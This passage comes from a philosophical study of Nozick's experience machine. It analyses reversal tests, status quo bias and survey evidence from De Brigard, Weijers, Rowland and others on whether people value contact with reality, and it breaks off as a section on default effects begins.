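Judgements about transition costs and risks can themselves be biased towards the status quo, so Bostrom and Ord add a longer test. In their story, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should pour more poison into the water to prevent this.

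Suppose average intelligence starts at 100, the poison takes away 10 points, and the therapy adds 10, so the average remains 100. When the poison disappears, the average rises to 110. A population that had never been poisoned could also have reached 110 by taking the therapy. If it would be absurd to poison the water to get back to 100, then 110 seems better than 100, and the unpoisoned population has a good reason to take the therapy too.

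The status quo can mean the present level of intelligence or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, and the story separates the two. Taking the therapy preserves the present level, whereas letting the poison disappear means not intervening. Anyone who judges that adding poison would be bad all things considered has already taken the risks and transition costs into account. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two routes to 110 might differ morally in other ways, since causing a change is not the same as allowing it, but they doubt the consequences would differ enough to matter.

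### Does the test apply to the machine?

Philosophers who defend hedonism often cite Bostrom and Ord, but their simple reversal test is awkward to apply to the experience machine. The test applies to quantities that vary continuously, and Bostrom and Ord say it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include an optimum. Spending a lifetime in a tank is about as large a change as anyone could make to a life.

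You could make the choice continuous by asking what share of your life to spend in contact with reality. But most people believe their share is already 100 per cent, which can't be raised. They can also easily explain, without appealing to coincidence, why their current share is best. If more contact with reality is always better, the maximum is best. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that Bostrom and Ord's test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they miss one way of meeting its burden of proof.

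Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run several experience machine surveys, says in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) that comparing Nozick's story with one that starts you inside the machine amounts to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. But Bostrom and Ord keep the starting point the same and reverse the proposed change, whereas Kolber keeps the two lives the same and switches which one you start in. Kolber's comparison suits the experience machine better, as long as the two lives do stay the same.

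### De Brigard's students

Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates this kind of question while he was a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the students had no previous exposure to philosophy. About 24 answered each version of the question.

In the story, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door on a Saturday morning. He tells you that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. *a response to experience machine* (2022), a blog post, quotes some of the original wording. The visitor describes any unhappiness you have felt as a preface to greater pleasure, then admits that you were connected by mistake in place of somebody else. He apologises and says you can either stay connected, with your memory of the conversation removed,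 or go back to your real life.

De Brigard varied what the students learned about that real life:

| Life outside the machine | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 46% | 54% |
| "Not at all like" their life so far | 59% | 41% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Students who cared only about reality would have left in every version. Those who cared only about pleasure would have stayed to avoid prison but probably left for Monaco, and those who cared only about keeping their current life would always have stayed. None of these motives alone fits the results, so the students either had mixed motives or differed from one another.

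The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half of the students chose to stay even though leaving would have given them reality and presumably more pleasure. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, argues that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether it is virtual or real. He thinks the same aversion explains why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, and concludes that their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

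Loss aversion could produce both refusals. According to Weijers, people value a prospective gain only about half as much as avoiding an equivalent loss. Suppose the machine's extra pleasure is worth 15 points to you and reality is worth 10. If you start in reality, you would gain 15 and lose 10 by entering the machine, but you count the gain as only 7.5, so you refuse. If you start on the machine, you would gain 10 and lose 15 by leaving, and you count the gain as only 5, so you refuse again.

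Another interpretation, suggested by Rowland (2017) in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, is that many people think reality is good for them in itself but that pleasure matters more. This would explain why many more of the students preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. This is reasonable, but hedonism explains the difference equally well, since a hedonist also has more reason to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. Rowland's point about the design is better. De Brigard tried to stop status quo bias from favouring reality by making the machine the status quo, so the bias could now favour the machine.

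The samples are also too small to support fine comparisons. With 24 people, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Only the prison result clearly differs from the others. Chance could easily account for the differences between 46, 50 and 59 per cent, so we can't tell whether stressing that life outside would be different persuaded anyone to stay, or whether the students found Monaco any more attractive than a reality they knew nothing about.

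### Two studies joined together

To find out how much the starting point matters, you would want to give Nozick's question and its reversal to people from the same group. De Brigard didn't test Nozick's own scenario, so his results are usually compared with those in Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, where 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84 per cent) chose reality over Nozick's machine.

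Weijers compares this result with De Brigard's prison version, in which only 3 of 24 students chose reality. He calls the difference large but warns that nobody can say how much of it comes from differences between the groups or the experimental conditions. Prison is also an odd comparison, because Nozick asked readers not to compare the machine with terrible alternatives. The version with no description of life outside is a better match. In that version, 54 per cent of students chose reality, which reduces the gap from about 71 percentage points to about 30.

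When the students knew nothing about life outside, slightly more than half wanted to leave the machine, even though it was their status quo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the share who chose reality when the question was reversed, but doesn't mention the prison, so a reader could easily conclude that nearly everyone who starts on the machine wants to stay there.

A 30-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance between two random samples of this size from the same population, so the starting point probably matters. But the students came from different groups, and the stories they read differed in more than the starting point. In a 2018 talk, Weijers put the effect of status quo bias at about 25 per cent, with a question mark on either side of the number.

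De Brigard restates his argument more boldly in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He names risk aversion alongside status quo bias as an influence on people's choices, and again uses the inverted scenario as support. Risk aversion is a plausible addition, because a student who chooses Monaco would be accepting a life she knows little about. It would also make staying in the machine easier to defend, since it is often sensible not to gamble your whole future.

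He also discusses Second Life, an online virtual world where people meet through digital characters they control, and some find meaning and fulfilment. But those users know that the world is virtual, and the people they meet there are real. The essay *contact with reality* points out that being plugged into a machine doesn't by itself determine how much contact with reality a person has. Second Life is good evidence that a virtual place can matter to people, but weak evidence that they would be content with friends who didn't exist. De Brigard's title also goes further than his 2010 data, which show at most that many people will give up reality to keep a life they know.

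### The people left behind

Weijers wrote a reversal of his own called the Trip to Reality. In it, you are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one. You take a blue pill and wake up in reality, which is much like the world you know but a little duller. Nearly all of your friends and family either don't exist or are in machines of their own. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't really the person you know as Dad. You can stay and make the best of it, or take a red pill and go back to your old life with no idea that it isn't real.

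Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, though he bases this on his experience of presenting the two stories, not on a survey. He calls the features he changed "purportedly irrelevant", but one of them is that you lose almost everyone you love, which most people would consider highly relevant.

Basil Smith made a similar complaint in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), arguing that the choice in De Brigard's study is a poor match for Nozick's. If you leave De Brigard's machine, you may lose all the relationships you have ever had. Nozick's scenario is much less clear about your relationships, since the machine could presumably give you the experience of keeping them. Smith also criticised the study's small samples, its use of students, and the lack of information about how De Brigard ran it.

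Amnesia makes the two stories even less alike. In Nozick's 1989 version, people who enter the machine forget that they chose to, so they won't miss what they left. In De Brigard's story, people who stay forget the conversation, but he doesn't offer to remove any memories from those who leave. They might grieve for years over a wife or a son who never existed. A hedonist would see that grief as a good reason to stay.

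Smith ran his own survey with people from two countries and a wider range of backgrounds. In one version, going back to reality meant starting a new life and forming new relationships, and 71 per cent stayed on the machine. In the comparable version of De Brigard's study, where life outside was nothing like their life so far, 59 per cent stayed. Weijers thinks Smith's stronger emphasis on starting again may explain most of the difference. He also takes the similarity of the two results as some evidence that students are fairly representative of reasonable people in general. That is a lot to infer from one comparison, especially when one group had only about 24 people.

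On relationships, Weijers concedes that Smith's results show the mismatch may make status quo bias look much stronger than it is. He still thinks the bias had a more than negligible influence on De Brigard's students. He had become less sure by the time of his 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Its slides raise the possibility that "most or all of that is about maintaining relationships" (Weijers, 2018), and he went on to test how much losing friends and family matters.

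Smith also wrote a version in which the people in your life are recreated for you in reality. This removes the loss but creates what Weijers calls the freebie problem. If everything else about your life stays the same, anyone who suspects that reality might matter even slightly should choose it, so choosing it would not show that they would give up any pleasure for it.

### Imagining a decision and making one

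Smith's most ambitious objection is that no survey could settle the matter, because people filling in a form can't fully adopt the state of mind of someone really facing such an important decision, with the fear and attachment it would involve. He concluded that some philosophical thought experiments can't be tested empirically. Weijers (2012) disagreed in *We can test the experience machine*, and Smith (2012) responded in *Affect, rationality, and the experience machine*.

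The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Weijers. It argues that people who are only imagining the choice are likely to think about it more rationally, and that philosophers want considered judgements about what is good for us, not predictions of what we would do in a panic. It replies to the complaint about students that the surveys were meant to check an inference philosophers had drawn from a supposedly common reaction, which doesn't require a sample of all humanity.

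Smith's objection would also weaken Nozick's original argument, because Nozick's readers were only imagining the choice too. If imagined choices are worthless as evidence, the standard case against hedonism loses its main support, regardless of De Brigard's results.

The objection is stronger when the question is whether to trust people's approval of the lives they actually lead. When the company asks Ines whether she wants to keep her companion, her decision is real. She would feel the loss in a way that De Brigard's students did not, so she may well be even more reluctant to give up what she has, but a survey of people imagining her position can't measure how reluctant she is.

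### Is it a mistake to prefer what you have?

De Brigard and Weijers treat the pull of the status quo as a source of error. Bostrom and Ord, however, mention an experiment in which about 90 per cent of students kept whichever gift they had been given at random, and they say that this might not be status quo bias. The students may have become attached to their gifts, and it isn't irrational to keep something you have come to like. Bostrom and Ord want to correct mistaken judgements about which outcome would be better, and someone who keeps a gift because she likes it need not have made one.

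The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias in favour of existing value. He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with somewhat more valuable ones. If only the total amount of value mattered, we should destroy a good painting whenever doing so would produce a slightly better one. Cohen thought this attitude leaves out what it is to cherish a particular thing. He also thought people can reasonably value something because of its place in their own lives. He would have hated to lose his old eraser, even if he could have had an exact replica. The bias has limits, since a big enough improvement can justify a replacement, and Cohen did not want to conserve injustice.

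Weijers takes a different view of a similar example. He says a child's first pair of shoes may be worth a great deal to a parent because they bring back happy memories, but that preferring them to something that would bring more joy would be irrational, other things being equal. Cohen could reply that other things are not equal, because these are the shoes his daughter wore. To call the parent irrational, you have to assume that the shoes matter only for the joy they bring, which comes close to assuming hedonism.

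Jacob Nebel applied Cohen's idea to this debate in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). He argued that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. According to some theories, whether a preference is rational depends only on whether it fits with the person's other attitudes, and Nebel thought these theories offer no plausible grounds for calling a status quo preference irrational. According to other theories, some things are worth preferring whatever a person's attitudes are, and existing things of value may be among them.

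A preference can reasonably depend on where a person starts, as friendship shows. A woman might refuse to trade her friends for strangers who are slightly funnier and kinder. If she had met the strangers first, she would have refused to trade them for her present friends. Her preference depends on whom she met first, but we wouldn't call her confused, because loyalty to particular people requires this.

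It is less clear that Cohen's argument supports staying on the experience machine. A man who refuses to enter it keeps a real marriage and real friends. If he finds out that he has been on the machine all along, his wife never existed and he has no marriage to conserve. He still has his memories, his character, and perhaps the poems he wrote there, but that is much less than he thought he had. So Cohen's bias gives people a stronger reason to refuse to enter than to refuse to leave, and it can justify both refusals only if what they have built on the machine is valuable enough.

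Even when reasonable, such a preference may not show which life is better for the person. Cohen defended reasons to conserve valuable things, and these need not be reasons of self-interest. The woman with loyal friendships can admit that she would have been just as well off with the strangers. She may be attached to what she has without believing it was the best option, like Harman's young mother, who is reasonably glad she had her child even though she had reason to wait.

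### What a reversal leaves open

If people's answers change when only the starting point changes, the framing has affected them. This is a real finding about Nozick's question, even given the studies' weaknesses, but we can't tell from it which answer to correct. A hedonist can say that starting in reality makes people irrationally afraid of the machine, and a critic of hedonism can reply that starting on the machine makes them too fond of an illusion.

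Averaging the answers would not solve the problem, even if the 84 per cent and the 54 per cent who chose reality differ only because of where the stories started them. Starting in reality may push some people towards it, and starting on the machine may push some away. The share who would choose reality without either push could then be anywhere between the two figures. The midpoint, 69 per cent, is the right estimate only if the pushes are equally strong, and nothing in the data shows that they are.

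Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test favours one answer only because nearly everyone agrees that it would be absurd to poison the water. There is no such agreement about leaving the experience machine. When De Brigard's students knew nothing about life outside, 54 per cent chose to leave and 46 per cent chose to stay, so their judgements about leaving can't settle whether to enter.

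## Surveys that vary the chooser, the device and what is lost

Since each starting point may influence people's answers differently, several researchers have tried to write a fairer question. Weijers removed suspected distortions one at a time, and in a later survey he had the reader's friends enter machines of their own. Others replaced the machine with a pill or made the two lives equally pleasant. People's answers change a great deal from one version to the next. A change in answer fails the frame condition when the two lives stay the same and only the presentation changes, but it may be sensible when the lives themselves change.

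### Choosing for Boris

The figure of 84 per cent for reality comes from an experiment that Weijers ran in August 2012 for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* He handed out survey sheets in four first-year classes, and each student answered only one of seven scenarios. To turn Nozick's story into a relatively unbiased one, Weijers removed details that might distract readers, then asked about a stranger instead of the reader, and then gave the stranger a past that favoured neither option.

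The stranger, Boris, has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half on an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Readers imagine that they have tried a machine and enjoyed it far more than ordinary life. They then say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family, friends and society.

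The machine was chosen for him by 54.5 per cent of respondents. Rowland (who now publishes as Rach Cosker-Rowland) gives the number of respondents as 82, but no whole number of people out of 82 makes 54.5 per cent. Weijers's endnotes give 77, which fits if 42 people chose the machine. A sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 points, so this is not a clear majority for the machine. Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

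The share choosing the machine rose by nearly 40 points between Nozick's scenario and this one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the result as support for status quo bias, but giving Boris a divided past seems to have done very little. Weijers reports a p-value of 0.457 for one comparison. The endnote doesn't name the two scenarios, but the next two notes describe an earlier run that compared Boris with and without the divided past, so this is almost certainly the pair. If the divided past made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in the expected direction, about 46 per cent of the time. Neutralising the status quo therefore had no detectable effect on its own in this sample. Weijers takes the p-value to mean that we can be nearly 55 per cent confident the gap is not due to chance, which is a common misreading.

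The divided past might still have some effect, because groups this small can easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. In the 2011 run, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris with the divided past, and 45 of 93 chose it for Boris without, a gap of 12 points (p = 0.051). The 2011 machine also let people make real decisions, whereas the 2012 machine only made them feel as if they did.

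Weijers gives a third set of figures in his 2018 slides, under a heading that covers both years. He attributes 16 points of the swing to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo, this time with a p-value of 0.025. Even on these figures, the divided past explains less than a third of the swing.

### Does a stranger get better advice?

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Researchers have interpreted this as a sign of bias, on the theory that people choose more rationally for others because they think more clearly about lives they are not attached to.

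It could also be a sensible response to knowing less. You know details of your own life, such as your Sunday calls to your brother and the book you have half finished. All you know about Boris's real life is that it contains nearly all his worst moments. Similarly, a woman who would hate to emigrate can reasonably advise a stranger with no ties to go. Her advice would be inconsistent only if she thought he had as much to stay for as she does.

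When people answer differently for a stranger than for themselves, we can't simply prefer the answer they give for the stranger. Detachment removes some bias, but it also removes information about what makes a particular life worth keeping. A friend who knew only that Ines was lonely might recommend an AI companion more readily than Ines would choose one, but the friend would not obviously be the better judge.

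### Refusals that ignored the story

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices. Of those who refused Nozick's machine, 34 per cent gave reasons that the story had ruled out, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, some worried that the machine would malfunction, and others said they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. About another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

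Discarding those answers, about 22 of the 66 refusals, would not overturn the result. Of the 57 students left, 44 chose reality, or 77 per cent. Some of the 22 would presumably have refused even if someone had corrected their misunderstanding. Examining only the refusals would also be unfair, since students who accepted the machine may have misunderstood it too. Weijers admits that the reason a student writes down may not be the real reason for her choice.

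He attributed a further 10 per cent of the refusals to overactive imagination, partly because some students called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia objects that Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as one of his reasons for refusing. A researcher who codes such answers as errors is close to assuming that only pleasure could be a good reason.

Professional philosophers also resist the story. Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that an experience machine would not provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was so primitive in its language, facial expressions and gestures. But Nozick had stipulated that the machine could provide them. Bramble's remark has also turned out to be a poor prediction of what people would get from talking to software.

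Christopher Belshaw raised a more interesting doubt in 2014. If you are an ordinary person and suddenly seem to rival Proust as a novelist, you will find it odd. To make your success convincing, the machine would have to alter your memory and psychology drastically, and the person enjoying it might no longer be you. The encyclopedia treats this as another case of imaginative resistance, since the story implies that you survive. That seems a little hasty, because a reader who can't see how the same person could undergo all this has understood the story but doubts that it describes a possible benefit to her.

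### A pill instead of a tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the device in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018). In their short version of the original story, 29 per cent of people chose the machine. When they offered an experience pill instead, 53 per cent chose it.

The pill is a more familiar way to change how you feel than the experience machine, and it doesn't require floating in a tank. But it also offers a different life. According to the encyclopedia, the pill changes how pleasant your experiences are without changing your perception of the world. A woman who takes it still has her real husband and writes her real book, and she enjoys both more. But she may lose feelings that suit the occasion. For example, she might feel wonderful at her mother's funeral, when some people would rather grieve.

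Someone who values contact with reality can therefore accept the pill and refuse the machine without inconsistency. The rise from 29 to 53 per cent is roughly what you would expect if many people wanted more pleasure but didn't want to lose contact with reality to get it. You would also expect it if people were used to pills and nervous about electrodes. A researcher could separate these explanations by offering a pill that puts people into a lifelong dream. If people refused it as often as the machine, the device would not be what bothered them.

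Hindriks and Douven also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. This pill is even less like Nozick's tank, because the person who takes it keeps acting in the real world, perhaps more effectively. Someone who thinks pleasure matters very little could still accept it, so enthusiasm for the pill would not be evidence for hedonism.

### When everyone you know has gone in

Weijers ran two surveys to follow up Smith's worry about lost relationships. He presented them at a workshop in October 2018, and the results are in unpublished conference slides. He recruited Americans with at least a high-school education through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and checked that they were paying attention.

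In the first version, set in 2062, you have to decide whether to accept a permanent place on an experience machine. You have tried one before and found it far more enjoyable than life outside, with none of the usual health problems. Each machine serves one person, so you would meet enhanced versions of your favourite people but nobody real. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said that accepting would be the best thing for them.

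Weijers calls this a clean version of Nozick's scenario and thinks that 42 per cent is a problem for anyone who uses the machine to argue against hedonism. The figure is far above the 16 per cent of his students who chose Nozick's machine, but both the respondents and the offer were different. Freedom from illness and disability is a large benefit that Nozick didn't mention, and a person could want it for reasons that have little to do with how pleasant life feels.

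The second version adds that all your family, friends and dependants have accepted places on their own machines. You will never have contact with them again, whether or not you accept, but on the machine you would seem to be with enhanced versions of them. Of 101 people, 68 per cent accepted, a rise of 26 points that chance would very rarely produce between groups of this size.

The share of people choosing reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent when reality no longer included their existing relationships. Weijers says this loss makes reality about half as valuable, but the percentages measure how many people chose reality, not how much they valued it. If a person values reality with her friends in it at 10 and the machine at 9, a loss of 2 points is enough to change her answer. The share refusing the machine could therefore fall by nearly half even if everyone thought reality had become only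 slightly worse. Someone who still refuses may also think reality has become much worse.

The added paragraph takes away your friends, but it also changes two other things. If everyone you love has accepted the machine, it is probably safe and appealing. Nobody will be left behind to miss you, either, which matters because people find it hard to set aside their duties even when asked to. All three changes favour the machine, and we can't tell from the survey how much each contributed.

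In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) uses the same two surveys to support a bolder claim, that reality matters less to people than other people do. He adds a thought experiment in which every other human is gone. You can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. Weijers expects you to choose the simulated people, but he reports no data on this. If he is right, some people prefer the appearance of company to real solitude, but the choice would not show that they think simulated friends are as good as real ones, because real friends are not an option.

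These answers count against the simple view that people value reality as such, whatever it contains. They don't show that approval is arbitrary, because an empty world is worse than a populated one on most theories of wellbeing, and a person whose answer didn't change at all would be harder to understand.

Weijers also looked at who would plug in. In the first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality, scored as more closed-minded, or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept. But he had tested many possible predictors, including personality, politics and religion, and he notes on the slide that he was "fishing" and had not yet corrected for the number of tests. Testing 20 irrelevant predictors at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about one significant result by chance. In the second survey, none of the three earlier results appeared again in the analysis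 he shows. Instead, people with more supportive relationships were more likely to plug in (p = 0.048). That could be because they had the most to lose by staying in an empty reality, but this result could easily be chance too.

### Equal pleasure, with and without reality

In Weijers's story, Boris gives up a lot of pleasure if he chooses reality. Rowland argues that this makes the story a poor test of hedonism, because people may value reality in itself but value pleasure more. Removing the extra pleasure would fix this.

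Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. His most enjoyable experiences have been divided equally between the two lives, the machine will not break down, and he will live just as long either way. Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life for his own sake. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

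A convinced hedonist ought to say that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, but the survey didn't offer that answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission severely undermines the study. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly objects that the surveys by De Brigard and Weijers didn't let people answer that they didn't know or report how hard they found the choice.

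Rowland replies that people could explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most said in some form that reality matters in itself. Rowland also argues that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If so, the eight ticks for the machine suggest at most about 16 indifferent people, and probably far fewer given what the eight wrote.

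The first part of this reply is good. The second fails if people who are almost indifferent have a reason to tick the box for reality, and they do. This is the freebie problem that Weijers raised about Smith's survey. Let *h* be the pleasure in each life, *c* the probability you give to the view that reality is good for people in itself, and *v* the amount of good it would add if that view were true. The expected values are then:

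Real life: h + cv

Machine life: h

The real life rates higher whenever *c* and *v* are both above zero, however small they are. In Nozick's scenario, the machine adds some extra pleasure, *g*, so the real life rates higher only if *cv* is greater than *g*. Refusing Nozick's machine therefore shows that someone would give up some pleasure for reality, while choosing the real life for Boris shows only that they prefer reality when it involves no loss of pleasure.

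Philosophers had already proposed comparisons like Rowland's. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp describes a rich and pleasant life in which a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. He compares it with a life that feels exactly the same from the inside but takes place on an experience machine. Hedonists must say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and most of us find that hard to believe.

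Eden Lin defends the same kind of comparison in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016). Lin argues that it has an advantage because nobody has to decide whether to plug in, so there is no status quo to protect. In the version that Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss in a talk on the freebie problem, the person on the machine also has nobody who cares about him or depends on him, which should keep worries about abandoned families out of the judgement.

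Lin's question is less vulnerable to the freebie problem than Rowland's, because it asks people to judge the two lives rather than choose between them. A hedonist with slight doubts has a reason to choose the real life, but she should still say that the two lives are probably equal. If she says that the real life is better, her doubts are not slight. Rowland asked what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", which a reader could take as asking for a judgment or a choice. A better survey would ask people to rate each life separately and let them give both the same score.

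Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements interfere even with our comparison of the paired lives. The novelist and scientist in Crisp's first life contributes to the world, while her twin on the machine does not, so we may admire the first without thinking that her life is better for her. This explanation is plausible for the scientific discoveries but less so for Nozick's deceived husband, since most people who pity him do not do so because he contributed too little.

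Stevenson suggests an explanation for much of this. He argues that people's answers to experience machine stories express calculations about what is worth trading for what, and don't directly express what they think is valuable. On this account, someone can consistently think that reality is good for her, refuse to give it up for a little pleasure, and give it up for a lot. Rowland's result is then compatible with the majority for the machine in Weijers's version. About 90 per cent choose reality for Boris when he loses no pleasure by it, but fewer than half do when he loses a great deal.

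The comparison between those two figures is rough, because Weijers asked New Zealand students, Rowland asked online workers, and Rowland changed several other details. But it suggests that most people seem to give reality some weight, even though their answers shift. It is much harder to say how much weight they give it, and a developer would need to know that before offering someone a more pleasant life with less contact with the real world.

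### Do philosophers answer more consistently?

If the details of a story easily sway ordinary people, perhaps we should ask specialists. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers many questions, including whether they would enter the experience machine. Of those who answered, 77 per cent said they would not and 13 per cent said they would. That is close to how Weijers's first-year students responded to Nozick's story.

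Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of the scenario and found evidence that their training does not make them immune to bias. According to the encyclopedia, they contradicted themselves across versions and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople showed signs of imaginative failure. One philosopher refused because "Gf would be sad", and another could not ignore a husband and son.

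These are excellent reasons for staying out of a real machine. Relying on them is a mistake only if the question is strictly about your own wellbeing. The philosophers presumably knew that it was, but they may still have been unable to set these reasons aside.

The problem also arises outside this thought experiment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a moral puzzle about a runaway trolley and a choice between public health programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The wording and order of the cases influenced the philosophers at least as much as they influenced other academics.

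Philosophers may also be biased. Most of them first read about the experience machine in a textbook that presented it as a refutation of hedonism, and they may be repeating what they learned. Their 77 per cent therefore supports the common reaction less than it seems to.

### How people judge other lives

Another way to study what people think about wellbeing is to describe a life and ask how well it is going. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) asked laypeople about characters whose inner states and outward circumstances differed. One character, much like Nozick's deceived husband, was a cheerful and satisfied man who did not know that his family and friends despised him. People rated his life before and after they learned of the deception.

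When Kneer and Haybron asked people whether a man was happy, was doing well or had a good life, his state of mind affected their answers to each question far more than his circumstances did. Circumstances mattered noticeably more for "doing well" and "good life" than for "happy", and about two thirds of people ignored them completely when judging happiness. Kneer and Haybron conclude that most people have a purely psychological idea of happiness and regard it as only one part of wellbeing.

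The result fits well with the idea that people give reality some weight, but less than they give to how a life feels. It doesn't fully support strict hedonism, because learning about the deception lowered people's view of how good the man's life was. It also doesn't fully support the view that the deception ruins his life.

Kneer and Haybron didn't test whether it matters that people get what they want, but two studies in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (2024), by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, did. (One of the four researchers accepts Nozick's argument, two reject it and one is undecided.) In the first study, 1,253 people read about a man whose happiness, success or fulfilment of his own wishes was high, neutral or low, and rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7. More of any of the three generally led to higher ratings, but happiness made the biggest difference. The average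 rating was 3.9 when his happiness was low and 6.7 when it was high, compared with 5.6 and 6.5 for getting what he wanted.

In the second study, the researchers set happiness against the other two. One character, Jenny, is a famous ballerina in Paris. She is unhappy from morning to night, but she has always wanted this life and would still choose it over any other. In another version, she teaches ballet in a small town and is happy, but wishes she were famous and living in Paris. The 1,128 participants gave an average of 3.7 to characters who were unhappy in the life they wanted and 5.6 to happy characters who wanted a different life.

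The ballerina fully endorses her life. She knows what it is like, nobody has deceived her, and she would choose it again. Yet people rated lives like hers slightly below the middle of the scale. These respondents, at least, did not think endorsing a life is enough to make it go well, or that wanting a different life is enough to make it go badly.

The researchers admit they can't be sure the happy teacher is as happy as the ballerina is satisfied, so the comparison may favour happiness. The stories also describe moods at length, with smiles, frowns and feelings on waking up, but cover what Jenny wants in a couple of sentences. Finally, the respondents were judging Jenny from outside, and some might change their minds if she told them they had missed the point of her life.

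We also don't know how far these judgements extend beyond the West. The early experience machine surveys relied mainly on students at English-speaking universities. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* links the modern emphasis on happiness to a particular Western history, in which the Enlightenment plays a large part. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) If that is right, people elsewhere might give less weight to the characters' moods.

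In a later study at a university in China, Inglis (2021) described machines that give everyone a constant high, like that of heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future that we should try to achieve. Inglis takes this as evidence against hedonism. But the question is about everyone's future rather than what is good for one person, so respondents could object on moral grounds. Some may also have pictured the machines as boring or squalid, even though users would feel nothing but pleasure. The study doesn't show whether Chinese students would refuse Nozick's machine, which offers at least the appearance of friends and achievements.

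In the table below, percentages are for people who chose the machine or pill, unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Sample | Change made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2012 survey | 79 students | None (Nozick's 1974 scenario) | 16% |
| Weijers, 2012 survey | 77 students | Choice is for a stranger who has spent half his life on a machine | 55% |
| Weijers, 2011 survey | 93 and 124 students | Stranger's past is divided between reality and machine | 48% without the change, 60% with it |
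| Hindriks and Douven | Survey participants | Pill replaces machine | 29% for the machine, 53% for the pill |
| Weijers, 2018 slides | 140 US online workers | Cleaned-up version of Nozick's scenario | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 slides | 101 US online workers | Family and friends are already on machines | 68% |
| Rowland | 81 online workers | Both lives are equally happy | 10% (8 people) |
| Löhr | Philosophers and laypeople | Several versions of the scenario | Philosophers only slightly more consistent |
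| Bourget and Chalmers | Professional philosophers | None (survey of philosophers' own views) | 13% would enter, 77% would not |
| Kneer and Haybron | Laypeople | Inner states and outward circumstances vary separately | Inner states matter far more, but circumstances count |
| Bronsteen and colleagues | 1,253 and 1,128 online workers | Happiness, success and getting what you want vary | All three count, happiness most |
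| Inglis | Respondents at a Chinese university | Pure pleasure for everyone, with no simulated world | 5.3% call it a good future |

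## Experiments on defaults, anchors and approval after the fact

Experiments find that people's answers about jobs, pensions and laws are unstable in the same ways as their answers about the experience machine, though the effects are often smaller than the first studies suggested. Instability about the machine alone would not be surprising, since nobody has ever been inside one. Other research finds that people's choices usually agree with what they think will make them happy.

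### Keeping what you have

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, you inherit a large sum from your great-uncle and choose among four investments. In other versions, he has already put much of the money into one of the four, and moving it costs almost nothing. With no existing investment, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds. When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47 per cent chose them, and when it was in something else, 21 per cent did.

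Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the answers to six such questions with two equations. Here *N* is the share of students who choose an option when nothing is the status quo:

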